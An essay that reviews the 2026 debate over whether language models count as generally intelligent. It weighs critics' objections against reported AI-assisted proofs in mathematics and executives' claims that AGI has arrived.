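Some critics call language models "stochastic parrots". They mean that the models recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it, and so must fail on truly new problems. This prediction makes the objection useful because people can test it.

Others say that language models lack a world model, an internal representation of how things behave. In passages quoted by Daily Nous and its readers, Chen and colleagues answer that having one requires only being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, a model that can predict what would happen to a full glass if someone tilted the table would have at least a simple world model. Ali Hasan, a commenter on Daily Nous, objects that this ignores Searle's Chinese room, which could answer such questions too. That is true, but the objection concerns whether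 a model understands, not how broad its competence is.

The objection that models lack bodies is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues say that we would call an alien intelligent even if it talked to us only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Another commenter, Will Conner, replies that Hawking did have a body, and that bodies matter because general intelligence requires adapting to feedback from one's surroundings. But a model without a body also adapts to feedback when it runs a program, reads the error message and changes the program, though this environment is much simpler than a kitchen.

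Daniel Story found an inconsistency in the same passage. If general intelligence means doing almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, and controlling a body is one of them, a system without a body may not meet the paper's definition. One reply is that "almost all" allows some exceptions, and another is that moving a hand isn't a cognitive task. Both are reasonable, but the objection can't also be dismissed as human bias, because the paper defines general intelligence by what humans can do.

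Conner also thinks that a generally intelligent system must form new goals in new situations. Chen and colleagues compare models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even though it spoke only when asked a question. They seem right about ultimate goals, since a tax adviser isn't less intelligent just because the client chooses the task. But a long task also requires smaller goals that nobody has listed, such as finding a missing receipt, and a system that couldn't set those would fail at much ordinary work.

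Chen and colleagues answer the complaint that models make things up by saying that people also have false memories and state them confidently. The best response to this is from a commenter called nikolasdi, who says that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where their knowledge runs out, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. If you know that a colleague is unreliable about dates, you can check just the dates, but you have to check everything when the errors could be anywhere.

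### Benchmarks and new problems

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in Nature and published a longer version online. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* argues that people coined the term AGI for flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that benchmark scores are poor evidence of it. Developers can train a model on a benchmark's questions or on close imitations of them. The paper cites a study of medical benchmarks in which models still answered accurately when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes. A model that answers correctly without the key information must be using some other clue, so its score doesn't measure medical judgment.

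They also cite economic evidence. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2025 that automation by AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and another report found that only a minority of firms were getting meaningful returns. Chen and colleagues reply that profit may result from general intelligence but isn't part of it. That is a good reply, and an estimate from 2025 doesn't measure what the models of 2026 can do. Slow adoption is still some evidence against general intelligence, because firms would have a strong reason to use a cheap worker who was competent at everything. But legal liability, habit and badly designed software would also slow adoption.

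Preparing for a test can't explain how a model solves a problem that nobody has solved before. Models had already solved a few of the many problems that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind when Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote. They answered that these proofs mostly recombined existing techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. That fairly described the evidence they had, but it was out of date by the end of May.

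### Similar answers from different processes

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In 1964 Herrnstein and Loveland reported training pigeons to distinguish photographs that had people in them from photographs that didn't. The pigeons could sort pictures they had never seen, but nobody would infer from this that they could reason flexibly about anything else.

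We don't draw that inference because sorting photographs is one narrow skill. If the pigeons could also write captions and discuss the photographer's choices, we would have to reconsider. The example is therefore a good reason to distrust any single test, but not a large and varied collection of evidence like the one Chen and colleagues rely on.

Their other example compares how people and models judged the reliability of news sources. The final classifications often matched. When the evidence was thin or mixed, though, people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even when the researchers had flagged the uncertainty. This is a serious weakness for anyone relying on the verdicts. But confidence is part of behaviour, so an examiner who took marks off for unjustified confidence would detect the problem without looking inside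 the model. The study shows that some tests leave out something important, but it doesn't show that behaviour can't reveal intelligence.

### Does knowing how a model works explain its behaviour away?

Vannacci (2026) objects in a letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind*, that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as two comparable black boxes. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, and we have no explanation for it other than intelligence. But engineers built language models and know that the models work by predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, and would accept that a system is AGI only if it did something that its known mechanism couldn't fully explain.

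No computer could meet that condition, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism. By the same reasoning, a complete account of the brain would mean that people weren't intelligent. A mechanism and an ability can explain the same event at different levels. A chess player's neurons explain why her hand moved, and her plan to trap the queen explains why it moved that piece. Engineers also know much less about a trained model than the phrase "token prediction" suggests. Leon Bergen, a co-author of Chen's (not the Ben Bergen of the Turing tests), told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how models' abilities emerged.

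The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the point in the comments on Daily Nous. In a grocery store, you can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real, but a glance would no longer be enough if you knew that many people had been making convincing imitations. The fact that engineers trained a model to produce human-sounding text is relevant in the same way, and taking it into account isn't prejudice.

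Maudlin is right that the same conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence from a model than from a person. But people can ask a model for things that an imitation couldn't supply, just as someone who suspects that an apple is wax can cut it open. Maudlin goes further and says that no output could be enough, because a lookup table like Block's could produce it. But no such table could exist, so it isn't a rival explanation of what an actual model does.

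Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, argues against functionalism, which he describes as the assumption that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. He says that engineers design models to show the signs of intelligence, so using the same signs to evaluate the models is circular. In his view, a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but we shouldn't say that it knows the law.

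He makes an exception for programming, because code either runs or it doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. This exception covers more than he seems to intend, since a proof is also either valid or not, and a bridge design either carries the load or doesn't. Training a model to sound plausible gives us a reason to discount plausible text, but it doesn't make an invalid proof valid. His objection is much stronger where there is no independent check on the result, as in his example of a chatbot that seems to console a lonely person, who feels better while becoming more isolated.

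### The unit distance conjecture

If you place n points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. In 1946 Erdős found that a rescaled grid gives slightly more. He conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the number of pairs per point would grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, however small.

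In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved this conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The conjecture ruled out any such δ, however small. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that value, multiplying the number of points by a million raises the guaranteed number of pairs per point by only about 21%.

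Erdős's grid can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems that have more symmetries, so they can produce many more differences of length one. Specialists in algebraic number theory already knew these systems well but were surprised that they had anything to do with points in a plane.

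The result refutes the suggestion that models solve only obscure problems. Noga Alon, a leading figure in combinatorial geometry, believes every mathematician in the field had thought about this one. The result is also evidence of breadth, because OpenAI says it used a general-purpose model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem.

It is less clear whether this refutes the point about recombination. The model used known tools, but in a field where nobody expected them to work, and much of the best human mathematics does the same. In March Terence Tao had said that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. His remark suggests that unexpected connections are part of what people value in a proof.

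### From May to November

OpenAI soon presented larger results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which range from group theory to lattice cryptography. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that roughly 10,000 agents worked on the problem and that the effort cost millions of dollars. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on closely related research with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, publicly questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from them.

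In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension. Christopher Sogge proposed the conjecture in 1991, and mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. It is roughly that waves can focus to an extreme degree only briefly, as Veja's *Entenda anúncio da OpenAI, criadora do ChatGPT* explains. The proof also settled the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to point in every direction, and Stein's restriction conjecture. According to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, the models produced the final proof on 18 October. A day later there was a version in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof.

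Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he and Claude had written it in about 17 million lines of Lean, and that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof the day after the announcement. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Alpöge admitted that his own summary of Claude's part of the argument "might make zero sense".

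Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted their own 79-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations. They too had worked out their result with the help of AI. According to Hindustan Times, they conclude that the equations allow an initially calm fluid to become infinitely fast without any outside force.

### What the proofs overtook

The parrot objection predicted that models would fail on truly new problems, and in mathematics that prediction was wrong. The claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models struggle with long chains of reasoning is also hard to defend in mathematics. Forecasters were too cautious. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis would come in 2050.

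Chen and colleagues' position in February now looks cautious too. They credited models only with the Turing-test and expert tiers, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the kind of achievement they put in the superhuman tier. This proof may not clearly belong there, because Alpöge chose the approach and because, although Lean shows that the theorem is true, nobody yet understands the proof well enough to say how original its ideas are.

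The proofs don't answer other objections. People still chose the problems, and proving a theorem doesn't show whether a model admits uncertainty when it rates a news source. Understanding AI suggests that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not carry over far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, so a model could prove it and still struggle to plan a wedding.

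One reason to take that possibility seriously is that software can check proofs. Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's attempted proofs is right. If software rejects every wrong one, 5,000 independent attempts have a better than 99% chance of producing a valid proof. A couple planning a wedding gets only one attempt, and may not discover until the day that the caterer has the wrong address. A model that is right once in 1,000 tries can therefore be excellent at finding proofs but useless for planning a wedding. The calculation shows that a valid proof isn't evidence that a model is reliable, though current models may be more reliable than the one in this example.

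### Work without a proof checker

Most work has no software that can reject every mistake. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can lay out a circuit board, build a 3D city scene and draft a tax return from a wage statement. No narrow system does all of these, so this is some evidence of breadth. But OpenAI chose the examples, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) says it is not yet clear how well Astra can do such work in the real world without critical errors.

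In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says he asked Astra to research a complex supply chain for chips, and it pointed out a part he hadn't thought to ask about. This bears on Conner's objection because nobody had set Astra the small goal of looking for gaps in the request. But this is one story from the head of the company that sells the model, and it doesn't show how often such suggestions are useless.

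The consultancy Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* describes the weaknesses. Models can ask questions to clarify what a user wants, but not reliably. They don't negotiate trade-offs, adapt to someone's preferences over months or build up the shared context that a colleague would, and Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends. This is Forrester's judgment, not a measurement. If it is right, the weaknesses would matter much more to someone who wants an assistant for a year than to someone who wants one circuit board.

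Even a complete record of what agents did at one company would be hard to interpret, because the success rate would depend on which tasks people chose to hand over. If agents can complete 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, their success rate is 80% when staff hand over only easy tasks and 45% when staff hand over equal numbers of each. The rate could therefore fall just because staff came to trust the agents with harder work.

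### Selected successes and selected failures

Whoever writes a test usually has to know the answers. An open problem has no known answer, so solving one shows an ability that no ordinary exam could have measured. Practical use also involves difficulties that examiners tend to leave out, such as unclear goals, missing documents, and colleagues who change their minds. A single success shows that a system can do something under some conditions, but not how often it succeeds.

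To know how often models succeed, we need to count their attempts as well as their successes. If one laboratory solves ten of 20 problems and another solves ten of 2,000, both can announce ten solved problems. OpenAI described its ten advances as "a selection". According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, a panel of mathematicians that advises OpenAI has recommended that AI companies explain how they select tasks when they publish results. This would help a great deal, particularly if the companies included the problems on which their models had made no progress.

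Selection can also make models look weaker than they are. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a report that two already available models could prove one of the ten results in their ordinary chat interfaces. Until someone asked them for a proof, they had appeared unable to produce one. An actual failure can also become outdated within months. Before November, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, though it improved a related result in the attempt.

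Critics also choose their examples selectively. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' article opens with an example of what Marcus calls "ridiculous AI fails". If a model handles ten million requests a day and makes an absurd mistake in only one of every 100,000, people will have 100 new examples to share every day. A screenshot shows that a kind of error can happen, and the error is informative about general intelligence if it recurs in ordinary work.

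The amount of help a model had also matters. An organisation that spends millions of dollars on 10,000 agents is different from a person who solves a problem alone, so the Navier–Stokes result is evidence mainly about the organisation and its agents together. The result still shouldn't be dismissed, since 10,000 calculators couldn't have solved the problem. But Chen and colleagues compare models with individual people, and the most useful cases for that comparison are those in which one model did the work from an ordinary request.

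### "AGI has arrived"

Business leaders have made much simpler claims. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, when AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now. I think we've achieved AGI," Huang answered (Fortune, 2026). He added, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." An AI could meet that definition with one lucky product that was popular for a month, even though a competent accountant would not meet it.

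OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that when people look back for the moment AGI arrived, "I think it might be about this model." According to Axios, Brockman personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

Three days later Huang dropped the qualification. In a post on X quoted by Fox Business, he wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, that "AGI has arrived", and that another 400,000 chips were "coming online next". He didn't define AGI in the post, but he and Nvidia have elsewhere defined it as a system that scores in the top tier on professional certifications and standardised tests in many fields. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia sold the chips and had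 invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. That financial interest is a reason to look for evidence that doesn't come from Huang, though it doesn't make his claim false.

Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat" (both quoted in Forrester). These are fair criticisms of the post, but they don't show that Astra isn't generally intelligent. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem also quotes Marcus as saying that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and that multiple reports suggested a genuine advance.

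Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if people didn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, but a few such failures wouldn't settle whether Astra is generally intelligent, because a generally intelligent system can have some strange gaps. Many such failures, across many kinds of everyday task, would be much stronger evidence that it isn't.

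Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney (not the Johnson who wrote about Chen's paper) questioned one of OpenAI's definitions of AGI, "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans, and smarter at what. She doesn't believe that Astra has reached AGI, because there is no stable definition to judge it by. The lack of a definition is a good reason to reject any flat announcement that AGI has or hasn't arrived.

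Some of the people most involved give the term "AGI" little weight. Altman had recently called it an "irrelevant marketing term" while also saying AGI was "sort of" here. TechSpot reports that Huang called the milestone senseless on an earnings call.

### Who moved the goalposts?

Forrester accuses the critics of changing their standard for AGI. It says that Marcus helped develop the ten-ability definition by which GPT-5 scored 57%, then shifted to ten requirements in a bet, and that several of these seem closer to superintelligence. Chen and colleagues similarly complain that people ask machines for perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries, which they would never ask of a person.

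Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse those who say AGI is here of weakening the definition. They say the term originally meant robust competence in new situations, and that some people now use it for high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of economically useful work.

The early definitions give each side some support. Chen and colleagues ask for less than Gubrud did in 1997. Their system needs no body and no aims of its own, while Gubrud's could take a person's place in almost any industrial or military operation. Quattrociocchi and colleagues fault models for lacking persistent goals, but that requirement is stricter than Legg and Hutter's 2007 definition, which they cite as part of the original standard. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment supplies the rewards, so an agent can score highly without inventing any goals.

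Changing a standard is sometimes justified. It was reasonable to stop treating chess as a test after Deep Blue won, because there was a specific explanation of how a narrow system could win. The same reasoning would justify giving less weight to mathematics if someone showed that training against proof checkers produces systems that are great at mathematics but incompetent elsewhere. A machine becoming good at mathematics wouldn't be enough reason by itself.

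Marcus and Forrester both wrote down their standards in advance, which helps, but an early standard can still be a bad one. Forrester published its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra. Their first stage, "competent AGI", covers systems that act effectively "within a specific domain" under close supervision. Forrester kept to its criteria when it declared that Astra had reached this stage. But a system that works in one domain under supervision isn't general in the ordinary sense, so the declaration is little evidence of whether Astra is general.

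*Turing cycles*, a philosopher's short reply to Chen and colleagues, attributes part of the confusion to their arguing for general intelligence but then calling it AGI, a term that many people use for superintelligence and associate with science-fiction robots. One person may therefore take "AGI is here" to mean that a machine surpasses everyone at everything, and demand evidence of that, while another may mean only that models are about as broadly competent as a person, and consider the demand unfair. They could agree about everything that models have done in 2026 and still accuse each other of changing the standard.
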